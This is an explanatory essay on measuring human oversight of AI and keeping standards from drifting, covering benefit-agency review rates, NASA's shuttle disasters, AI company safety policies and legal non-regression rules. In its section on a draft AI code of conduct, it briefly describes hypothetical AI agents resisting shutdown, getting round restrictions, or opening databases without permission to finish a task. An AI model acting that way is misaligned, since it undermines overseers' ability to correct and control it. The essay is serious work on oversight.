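Past arrangements mostly reflect what was possible at the time. If officials read every file in 2015, they probably had no other way to process them, and they may have read many badly. People have also handed over many tasks, such as long division, without regret. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

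Figures on AI use have a related weakness. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed indicators don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may be able to build far more than before, or may no longer know what the program does. The share of code written by AI would be 100% in both cases. The post suggests also interviewing users and checking how well people can predict what a system will do. One reply cites the piano as a technology that adds to people's control, since it lets composers write music they could never work out with their voices alone.

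A target avoids this problem because it can specify what people should be able to do, however much AI they use.

### How to justify a number, and how it can slip

An agency could start by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it prevents. Suppose a review takes $30 of an official's time, the software is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers catch half of its errors, and an uncorrected error costs a claimant $4,000. On average, a review then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $40 of harm, so it is worth doing. If an error would cost only $500, a review prevents $5 of harm and isn't worth doing. If an error would cost $4,000 in 70% of the agency's decisions, and $500 in the rest, the target is for officials to review 70% of decisions.

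People will disagree about these inputs even when they have the same information. A family that lost its home over a wrong decision would put the harm far above $4,000. Others will say that the calculation leaves out the best reasons for human review, such as the right to have a person hear your case. A target therefore remains a judgement, whereas a fixed or rolling baseline can be taken from records once someone has chosen the year.

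The people who set a target may also have to meet it. An agency that reviews 55% of its decisions will probably find reasons to set the target at 50%. It could also keep a 70% target and meet it by counting every signature as a review.

A more serious problem is that the agency can keep lowering its target. If the target falls from 70% to 65% to 60% over three years while the actual share falls from 65% to 60% to 55%, the agency reports the same five-point shortfall every year. Each cut might be reasonable. For example, if the software's error rate halves to 1%, a review that costs $30 prevents only $20 of harm, and the agency has a respectable argument for dropping it. Gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of cuts justified in this way.

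The agency should add a minimum that doesn't depend on how good the software is, such as being able to handle urgent cases without it. It should also print its earlier targets beside the current one. Neither measure stops an organisation from accepting worse results while its written standard stays the same.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to state a target in words is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control before anyone had explained what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions.

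One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They illustrate a failure with a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

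An agency could check for tracking by changing one fact in a claim at a time. Suppose its software refuses a claim because the form arrived late. If the agency adds that the claimant was in hospital, which its rules excuse, the software should accept the claim. If the agency changes only the claimant's postcode, the software should still refuse it. This test doesn't require anyone to understand how the software works inside.

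The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this condition even when everyone means well. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system, so no one person meets both requirements. The same could easily happen between a software supplier and a benefit office.

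On this account, putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information, time or options to change anything. It may not be necessary either, because the reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators. A fully automatic system could therefore meet the standard if it tracked their reasons closely and someone understood it and answered for it.

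This makes the account more useful for judging a single system than for measuring human influence in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, and that deciding whose reasons count is a moral choice. A benefits system that carried out one minister's wish to refuse as many claims as possible could satisfy both conditions. The idea is also hard to apply consistently, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in how people apply it.

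### Requirements for the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, although the EU has postponed the date when such duties begin to apply. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

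- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate.

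The list is a good account of the abilities a reviewer needs, but it doesn't cover whether reviewers use them. An official may have all five on paper and still never look at a case closely enough to want to override the software. The article does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which gives a regulator some grounds to ask for evidence, but it doesn't specify a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is about that gap.

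Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, places requirements on the AI itself. The company's models must never resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they must also keep to the limits their operators set and not expand their own goals, and that any AI agents they delegate work to must follow rules at least as strict. The draft ranks human control above completing a task. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must treat any violation of the code as a failure, so an agent that finished its work by getting round a restriction would have failed. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

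This ranking matters most when control and results conflict. If a model can clear a backlog of 5,000 claims only by using a database it has no permission to open, the code requires it to leave the backlog. But a model could obey the code perfectly in an office where nobody ever corrects it or considers shutting it down. People there could reliably shut the model down but would have very little influence over ordinary decisions, so an indicator has to cover both.

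### Measuring power in bits

Some researchers have tried to define human power mathematically. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, begin with everything a person might want and ask how likely that person would be to get each thing if he or she tried. Their formula for one person's power, with the value they suggest for its main setting, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

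Here *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person attains goal *g*, reduced for any delay, and Σ means the sum over all possible goals. Someone who can immediately secure any one of eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably attain. With only an even chance of each outcome, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, which gives one bit, the same as two certain options.

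An older measure, also called empowerment, calculates how much information a person's actions can transmit to the later state of the world. On this measure, eight buttons that each reliably do something different score three bits, even if none is labelled. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that a remote control for the whole universe gives you little power if you don't know what the buttons do. Heitzig and Potham's formula can allow for this because it includes a model of what people know and how they behave. A person who presses the eight buttons at random has a one-in-eight chance of any particular outcome, so the sum falls from 8 to 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8.

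To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those with less power. In its simplest form, it is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*I*)

where the sum is now over people. If two people have three bits each, *P* is 2. If one has five bits and the other has one, *P* is only 0.9, although the total is still six bits. The minister who controls everyone's benefits would therefore raise this score very little, which is an advantage over the tracking condition.

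The formula leaves out how much each goal matters. Choosing among eight colours for an appointment letter counts as three bits, while being able to have a benefit refusal upheld or reversed counts as one. The formula also requires a model of every relevant state of the world, how people act and what follows. No agency has such a model.

For gradual disempowerment, the measure's most worrying omission is who holds power over the AI. The formula takes the AI's behaviour as given when calculating a person's chances, so someone whose AI will grant any one of eight wishes has three bits even if nobody could replace or overrule that AI. A reply to the forum post raises the similar case of the citizens of the Culture in Iain Banks's novels, who live very well but have no real power over the machines that run their society. They would probably score highly. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure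 as an objective for AI agents, and it is some way from being usable as a public statistic.

### Testing whether reviewers really review

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* takes a more practical approach. It proposes sending overseers unmarked decisions that they ought to reject and counting how many they fail to flag. This exposes "rubber-stamping", where people approve everything, even if their signatures and job titles look right.

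Suppose an agency plants 200 wrong recommendations in a year and its reviewers catch 108 of them, or 54%. Some of the errors might have been too hard for anyone to catch, so the agency also gives the same cases to officials who have plenty of time and can't see the software's recommendation. These officials get 90% of the cases right. If careful reviewers would normally catch 90% of the errors and rubber-stampers would catch none, about 54/90 = 60% of the agency's reviews are careful.

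The agency should mix in correct recommendations too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should use invented claimants, so that a missed error doesn't leave a real person unable to pay rent. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. The planted errors also have to be rare. If reviewers normally see one wrong recommendation in 50 and the test raises that to one in five, they will be more alert than usual and the test will overstate how well they normally catch errors.

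Other evidence can support the test. Counts of overrides are useful once someone has independently checked how many decisions should have been overridden. Successful appeals reveal errors that reviewers missed. If claimants win 30% of appeals against decisions that officials had supposedly reviewed, many of those reviews were poor. A low number of appeals is weaker evidence about the quality of review, since people may not know they can appeal or may expect to lose.

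The agency can test whether it still depends on the software by switching it off for a day. Suppose it normally decides 1,000 claims a day, 120 of them urgent. If its staff can decide 150 without AI, they can handle all the urgent claims, but they couldn't run the service for long. If they can decide only 60, the right to stop the software is nearly useless, because using it would leave half the urgent claimants waiting.

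A reply to the forum post warns that planted cases mostly cover failures that are expected and easy to test for. They can miss failures caused by the institution's incentives. Staff may spot a fault but not act on it because they fear legal liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly. A reviewer might correctly flag a case in ten minutes, and a manager might then leave it for five months. The agency can catch some of these failures by following each planted case until somebody corrects the decision. It will learn less about what happens when 40 flags point to the same software fault and fixing it would mean admitting that thousands of earlier decisions were wrong.

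### One indicator, four reference points

With these tests, an indicator can measure substantive review as well as signatures. If officials sign 92% of an agency's decisions and planted cases suggest that 60% of their reviews are substantive, then about 55% of decisions (0.92 × 0.60) receive substantive human review. The table compares this invented figure with all four kinds of reference point.

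| Reference point | Value | Shortfall now | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: the reference year | 90% | 35 points | How much review has the agency lost since then, for any reason? |
| Rolling baseline: last year | 60% | 5 points | Is the share still falling, and how quickly? |
| Counterfactual baseline: estimate without AI | 80% | 25 points | How much of the loss did AI cause? |
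| Normative target | 70% | 15 points | How much more review does the agency need? |

Together, the figures show that AI accounts for 25 of the 35 points lost since the reference year and other causes, such as budget cuts, account for ten. The target is still 20 points below the reference year's level, and the agency should have to explain why it accepts that loss.

A manager who saw only the five-point change might call the service stable, while a campaigner who saw only the 35-point fall might demand a return to 90%, which would include many reviews the agency has good reason to think unnecessary. The agency could close the 25-point gap to the target without withdrawing the software.

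To do so, it would need to raise the share of signed reviews that are real from 60% to 76%, since 0.92 × 0.76 is about 0.70. It wouldn't need any more signatures. If it makes 20,000 decisions a year, an official would have to read the file properly in 3,000 more cases. At an hour each, this would take the working time of about two people.

Some of the four shortfalls are more reliable than others. With 200 planted cases, the 55% has a margin of error of about seven points, even if the 90% catch rate for careful reviewers is exactly right. The shortfall from the target is large enough to be clearly real, but the change since last year could be due to chance, because both years have a similar margin and the difference between them is uncertain by about ten points. Reducing that uncertainty to five points would take about 800 planted cases a year, which would roughly triple the number of wrong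 recommendations that reviewers see and make them unusually alert. Averaging the results over several years would be better.

The estimate without AI is even weaker. If the true value could be anywhere from 70% to 88%, AI's effect could be anywhere from 15 to 33 points. The 90% figure for the reference year is also weak, because nobody planted cases then and it has to come from old files.

If the share is 55% again next year, the rolling shortfall will drop to zero, although people will have regained no control. The agency could also eliminate the target shortfall by lowering the target to 55%. The fixed baseline would still show a loss of 35 points, so the agency should publish that figure beside the target even if it does not intend to return to 90%.

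## Stopping acceptance standards from drifting inside organisations

An organisation can leave its written target unchanged and still accept worse results by granting one exception after another. Suppose an agency allows its benefits software to get at most 2% of decisions wrong. One year the rate is 2.4%, and managers approve the software anyway because the gap is small and most of the errors were minor. If they keep approving results up to 20% worse than the last one they accepted, they could be accepting 5% by the fifth review, even though each decision looks reasonable compared with the one before it.

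The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. The term comes from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### From no erosion to some erosion

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of several segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design assumed the gas would never damage the rings, but on the second flight, in 1981, it burned away part of one.

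Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a repeated cycle in NASA's shuttle programme. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally recorded it as a problem, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became part of the evidence for the next review.

| Flight | Damage | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | One ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Engineers blamed the putty that shielded the ring, and changed it |
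| February 1984 | Erosion of up to 0.040 inches | They calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed in tests |
| January 1985, after record cold | Gas got past the first ring in two joints | The second ring was a backup, and such cold seemed unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | One ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged too | They blamed a weak leak test, and strengthened it |

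The 1984 analysis in effect replaced the original rule that any erosion was a fault. Engineers now expected erosion of up to 0.090 inches. The calculation was serious work, but it dealt with how much damage a ring could survive, not why gas was reaching the ring. On a flight in April 1985, the erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum, and engineers found a separate explanation for that flight instead of returning to the rule of no erosion. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for every flight up to Challenger's last.

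Vaughan, in *System Effects*, gives three reasons why capable people missed the pattern. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested the latest repair had worked. Some were weak, because they came from conditions nobody expected to recur. Others became routine, and damage that appeared regularly seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

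The 24 safe flights before the accident were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of ending in disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed 38% of the time.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, also killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The designers of the heat shield had assumed no debris would hit it, but foam damaged it on the first shuttle flight, in 1981. Vaughan notes that NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles before that flight, so it treated the strikes as a maintenance problem from the start. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings, but left no similar record of concern about the foam.

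The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that managers had discussed foam insulation during the Challenger inquiry. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, cited large pieces hitting the shuttle there as an example of how well his programme managed risk.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam broke off a shuttle's external tank and hit one of the boosters. Foam from the same part of the tank later struck Columbia. Managers asked for an explanation of the October strike but let the shuttle keep flying, and eventually set the deadline for that explanation at 6 February 2003, five days after Columbia broke up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people throughout NASA had tolerated foam strikes "without sufficient engineering justification", and that the safety staff had been silent.

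### Disaster without rule-breaking

The presidential commission on Challenger mostly blamed managers for failing to pass bad news upwards and for taking growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". In Vaughan's account, almost everyone followed the rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was "playing 'Russian roulette'". NASA's pre-launch reviews were formal, adversarial and open to all, and people throughout the agency knew about the O-ring erosion. They had followed every procedure and were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety.

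Other engineers have given a blunter explanation. Jones, in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, writes that NASA had neglected safety and that its managers underestimated how dangerous the shuttle was. Roger Boisjoly, who worked for the company that made the boosters, thought the launch decision was unethical. The evening before, he and his colleagues had advised waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. Boisjoly complained that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

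The critics are most convincing about that last evening, and Vaughan about the four years before it. Jones's point also fits Vaughan's account quite well, since people who have normalised a danger will underestimate it. The earlier years matter more for designing oversight. An auditor looking for broken rules in 1984 would have found little wrong, because the engineers had an approved analysis to justify each flight. To notice the drift, the auditor would have had to compare the current limit with the original one.

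### Experiments on lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but didn't, largely by chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) described a project manager to students and to NASA employees and contractors, varying only whether the manager's decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure, so their ratings mostly reflected luck.

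In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated vehicle and risked damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that this group felt less at risk and made riskier choices.

Feeling safer after years without harm can be sensible. Suppose an official thinks a system's chance of causing serious harm in any year is either 5% or 40%, with both equally likely. The average is 22.5%. After three years without harm, the lower figure is four times as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to 12%. But if the official knows the chance is 22.5%, three years without harm shouldn't change that estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained why their participants felt safer, and concluded that it wasn't the main reason. Participants didn't necessarily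 think failure had become less probable.

Near misses can make experts less cautious too. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a later study in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters made decisions about flood insurance and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate.

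The effect can reverse, however. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people become more careful if they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but less careful if they see it as one they avoided. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley found that people took less protective action after hearing about a harmless near miss than after hearing about one with visible damage, or no near miss at all. Outside the laboratory, a study found that the false alarm of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated, had little effect on whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

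These findings come mostly from individuals' decisions in invented situations, so they can't show how fast an organisation's standards will slip. They do suggest how to write an incident report. If an official stops a wrong benefit refusal an hour before it takes effect, a report that a family came within an hour of losing its rent money is more likely to make managers look for the fault than a report that "the human check worked", which is equally true but will reassure them.

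### How Anthropic revised its safety policy

AI companies write their own acceptance standards for dangerous capabilities. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied capability thresholds to required safeguards. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to make the model harder to misuse and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) harder to steal.

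| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic undertook to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for more dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, and separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4, by July 2026 | Anthropic revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons |

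PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call that version the most significant update to the policy so far.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before the slower laboratory trials finished. Second, the American government had moved towards promoting AI instead of regulating it. Third, a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against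 the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

The employee who led the revision defended it in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its rivals didn't make similar ones. But the employee accepted that people had easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic replying to the post said Anthropic's staff had never described the commitment as conditional on what other companies did, and called the change to a conditional policy massive. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word.

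Version 3.0 doesn't fit Vaughan's pattern very well. NASA's engineers came to believe that erosion was safe, whereas Anthropic didn't argue that its models had become less dangerous. It announced the change and kept a stricter set of safeguards as its recommendation for the industry, so outsiders can still measure the gap between the two. But only the first reason concerns how well anyone can measure the danger. The other two concern what Anthropic can achieve while its rivals do less. These may justify a company changing its plans, but they don't give the public grounds to consider the remaining risk acceptable.

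The smaller revision of May 2025 looks more like drift. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May, and eight days later released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. While preparing the safeguards, it may have learned which thieves it could realistically stop. Even so, a company that changes a requirement just before having to meet it should publish what it learned and an assessment of whether it would have met the old wording.

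In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI instead reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. This could still weaken safeguards everywhere, but outsiders knew the conditions in advance.

### Telling revision from drift

A standard set in 2023 is bound to contain mistakes, and refusing to correct them would also be dangerous. But a revised threshold can look the same whether people learned something or merely got used to missing the old one, so anyone judging the change needs evidence about how they reached the new threshold.

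| Evidence | Suggests a justified revision | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | New data on the danger or the safeguard | Cost, delay, or no accident so far |
| Timing | Before anyone knows the next result | After a failure or just before a likely one |
| Direction over several revisions | Some tighten the standard, some loosen it | Nearly all loosen it |
| Result under the old rule | Published, with an explanation | Missing |

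No single revision is decisive. Data that justify a change often arrive at an inconvenient time, and early standards may have been too strict on purpose. But if each revision were equally likely to tighten or loosen a standard, eight in a row would all loosen one only once in 256 times, so a long run of loosening needs an explanation.

An agency could also test for drift directly by giving the original rule and the current data to experts who haven't seen any of the earlier approvals. If managers approved all of the last 20 software updates and the experts reject 12, the agency should find out why. The managers may know something useful that the experts don't, or they may have approved each update because the previous one was nearly as bad. The experts should decide before they talk to the managers. Vaughan found that newcomers who object to a practice may go along with it once they learn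 the logic behind it and hear that "this is the way we do it here".

### Keeping a standard in place

The first safeguard is to write the acceptance criteria before the results arrive. Medicine provides good evidence for this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American health institute. Before 2000, when researchers began having to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is so large that preventing researchers from choosing outcomes late probably explains some of it.

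Criteria for AI also need to include a rule for unclear results, which Anthropic's biological tests suggest will be common. For example, an agency could decide in advance that if the margin of error around the software's error rate includes the 2% limit, the software stays out of use until a larger test gives a clear result. Otherwise managers will have to interpret an ambiguous result when a launch depends on it.

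An agency should also log every waiver, recording the original rule, the measured value, the reason, who approved it and when it expires. The Challenger commission complained that NASA's system for tracking problems had let flights continue with no record of waivers or launch constraints. NASA then began recording all anomalies and analysing trends, but this work deteriorated after budget cuts, and Columbia's foam strikes continued. A log doesn't help much unless somebody has the time and authority to act on it, though managers would at least have to reconsider each waiver when it expired.

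Anthropic already publishes something similar for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the full text of each goal the company has finished or substantially changed. According to one entry, in February 2026 the company set a goal for testing its own safeguards, due by January 2027, and completed it in October 2026. Readers can check the result against the original wording, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

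Slow drift is much easier to see when an organisation compares its results with the original rule. An Engineers Ireland article recommends tracking deviations, the measured differences between expected and actual performance, because people can argue about what counts as a failure but not about a recorded gap. In its example, complaints about acceleration rose from under 10% of all complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009, while the share for a similar Honda stayed low. A deviation doesn't identify its cause, and publicity can also produce complaints. The agency from the start of this section would show its 5% error rate in each report beside both the 2% limit and last year's 4.1%.

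Leaders can make people more likely to report such gaps. In research at NASA, Peter Madsen and colleagues found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency (BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*). Trying this takes few resources, but an agency can't rely on it when a deadline is close.

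The last safeguard is reviewers who don't answer to anyone responsible for the schedule. After Challenger, the commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to check. CAIB therefore recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

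The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 successful flights in a row was about two-thirds. Independent reviewers also didn't have the final say. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed a launch because of the remaining risk from foam. The agency's administrator overruled them, and the flight returned safely. But their objections were on record, so nobody could later cite the launch as proof that everyone had found the risk acceptable.

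Under version 3.0, Anthropic must in some circumstances have outside experts review its risk reports, with little or nothing redacted. Anthropic appoints these experts, who must have no major conflicts of interest. Their task is to criticise its reasoning in public, not to approve or block a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants a law that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. That would come closer to what CAIB recommended, provided the evaluators' funding didn't depend on the companies.

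Outside reviewers can get used to an organisation's habits too. Vaughan suggests bringing in trained observers to study its culture and replacing them every year. An agency that replaced all its AI reviewers every year would lose some expertise each time, so it could replace half of them instead. The newcomers could judge a set of old cases before seeing how their predecessors decided them.

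## Writing the reference point into law: standstill and non-regression clauses

An organisation that can rewrite its own standard can always lower it. Lawmakers can limit this by forbidding reductions or allowing them only for good reasons. Lawyers call such a rule a standstill duty or a non-regression clause. It needs a reference point, because nobody can tell whether protection has fallen without knowing the level it started from.

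Suppose that when a non-regression rule took effect, the law required officials to re-examine 80% of disputed benefit decisions. Parliament later raised the requirement to 90%, then cut it to 85% during a budget crisis, and the courts accepted its reasons for the cut. The government now proposes 82%.

| Reference point | Level | The proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The day the rule took effect | 80% | Two points above |
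| Just before the new measure | 85% | Three points below |
| The highest level ever reached | 90% | Eight points below |

The level just before a new measure differs from the highest level so far only because the courts allowed an earlier cut. If nobody could ever justify a reduction, the two levels would always be the same.

### The level that existing rules protect

The trade agreement between the EU and the UK uses a fixed date, 31 December 2020, when Britain's post-Brexit transition ended. Neither side may reduce its labour, social or environmental protection below that day's level if doing so affects trade or investment between them. Both sides can look up what the law was then, but the rule doesn't protect anything they have added since. If Britain gave workers five extra days of leave in 2028 and took them away in 2031, it would be back at its 2020 level and not in breach.

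The UN's International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments to make progress on those rights as far as their resources allow. In 1990 the committee that monitors the treaty added that governments must fully justify any deliberate step backwards, which means comparing a new measure with the situation just before it. In 2012, when many governments were cutting spending, the committee's chair wrote that cuts should be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and should leave a minimum core of each right intact. The committee can criticise a government but can't strike down its laws.

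Some rules don't specify a level. The Escazú Agreement of 2018, for example, which covers environmental information, participation and justice in Latin America and the Caribbean, lists non-regression among its guiding principles without defining a baseline.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) left a similar question open in *Repubblika* (2021), a judicial independence case in which a Maltese association challenged a system that gave the prime minister a decisive role in appointing judges. The CJEU held that a member state can't change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, a value it accepted on joining the EU. But the court upheld Malta's system. That system had been in the constitution since the country joined in 2004, according to Agence Europe's *Malta's system for appointing judges complies with EU law, Court confirms*, and in 2016 Malta had added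 a committee to vet candidates.

Lawyers can still argue about what would happen if Malta abolished that committee. Its protection of judicial independence would fall below the highest level reached since 2004, but not below the 2004 level itself. The judges also required a country's rules to remove reasonable doubt about the independence of its courts. Without such a minimum, a country that joined with weak courts could keep them.

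### Belgium's test

Belgian courts have derived a standstill duty from Article 23 of the constitution, which guarantees rights such as social assistance, decent housing and a healthy environment. They ask whether a measure significantly reduces protection, whether a reason of public interest justifies the reduction, and whether the reduction is proportionate to that reason.

PwC Legal's *No U-turn on LEZ* (2025) describes how the Constitutional Court applied this test to traffic in Brussels. A 2022 decree would have banned more of the older, dirtier vehicles from 1 January 2025, but in March 2025 the region postponed the ban until the end of 2026. The region argued that this kept the status quo, since the ban had never been enforced. The court instead took the most recent properly adopted rule as the baseline, whether or not it had been put into practice, and so found that postponing the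 ban was a significant reduction.

The region also said it was protecting poorer households from having to replace their cars. The judges found no concrete evidence that these households owned most of the polluting vehicles, and pointed out that poorer people are also among the most vulnerable to dirty air. The delay applied to everyone, although the region could have helped particular groups. In September 2025 the judges suspended the delay, pending a full ruling.

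They used the same test in a 2026 case about people whom reception centres could not house suitably. Denying these people financial help was a significant and unjustified reduction, according to VIVAT International's *Protecting Human Dignity* (2026).

The word "significant" keeps trivial disputes out of court, but it could allow a series of small cuts. Suppose judges compared each reduction only with the level just before it and ignored any reduction under 10%. A government could then cut a benefit by 9% five times and leave people with 62% of the original amount. To prevent this, judges would have to add up the cuts since some fixed date.

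### One class in one element

The Water Framework Directive's ban on deterioration deals with small steps better, because it relies on the ecological classes that run from high to bad. The main case began in 2011, when a German authority approved dredging in the river Weser that would deepen parts of the shipping channel by up to 1.16 metres. The authority expected conditions in some stretches to worsen, but not enough to lower any stretch's class, and concluded that this was not deterioration. An environmental group sued, and a German court asked the CJEU what "deterioration" meant.

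Under the "status classes theory", a water body deteriorated only if its overall class fell, while the competing "status quo theory" counted any harmful change as deterioration. The CJEU took a position between the two in *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), usually called the Weser judgment. It held that deterioration occurs as soon as one quality element, such as fish or plants, falls by one class. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts.

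This invented river shows why the overall class was not enough:

| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Moderate | Moderate |
| Invertebrates | High | Moderate |
| Plants | Good | Moderate |
| Overall class | Moderate | Moderate |

The worst element, here the fish, determines the overall class, so the class does not show the damage to everything else. Under the status classes theory, the project would be legal. A river already in the lowest class would have no protection, since it could not fall any further.

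Germany had argued that harm should count as deterioration only if it was serious when weighed against economic interests. The CJEU replied that such weighing belongs in the directive's exemptions, not in the definition of deterioration. An authority must therefore first determine whether a project would make the water worse. If so, it must refuse permission unless an exemption applies. The main exemption allows physical changes for reasons such as an overriding public interest, if the developer limits the damage and has no significantly better option.

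An element can still decline within its class. With the invented boundaries used earlier for the "good" class, its ratio could fall from 0.79 to 0.60 without breaching the ban. But the boundary is fixed, so the project that takes the ratio to 0.59 breaches the ban, however small its effect.

The directive also shows why a target alone can't prevent decline. People could read its first draft as allowing rivers in the high class to deteriorate to the good class, so the European Parliament had a separate ban on deterioration added.

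### The EU loosens its own ban

In 2022 the CJEU ruled that even brief deterioration required an exemption. As Cardesa-Salzmann (2022) explains in *Programmes and projects leading to only temporary and short-term deteriorations*, the ruling contradicted guidance from the Commission and national governments, which France had followed in a decree. According to the *Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026), negotiators reached a deal to amend the directive in September 2025, and the amendment took effect in May 2026.

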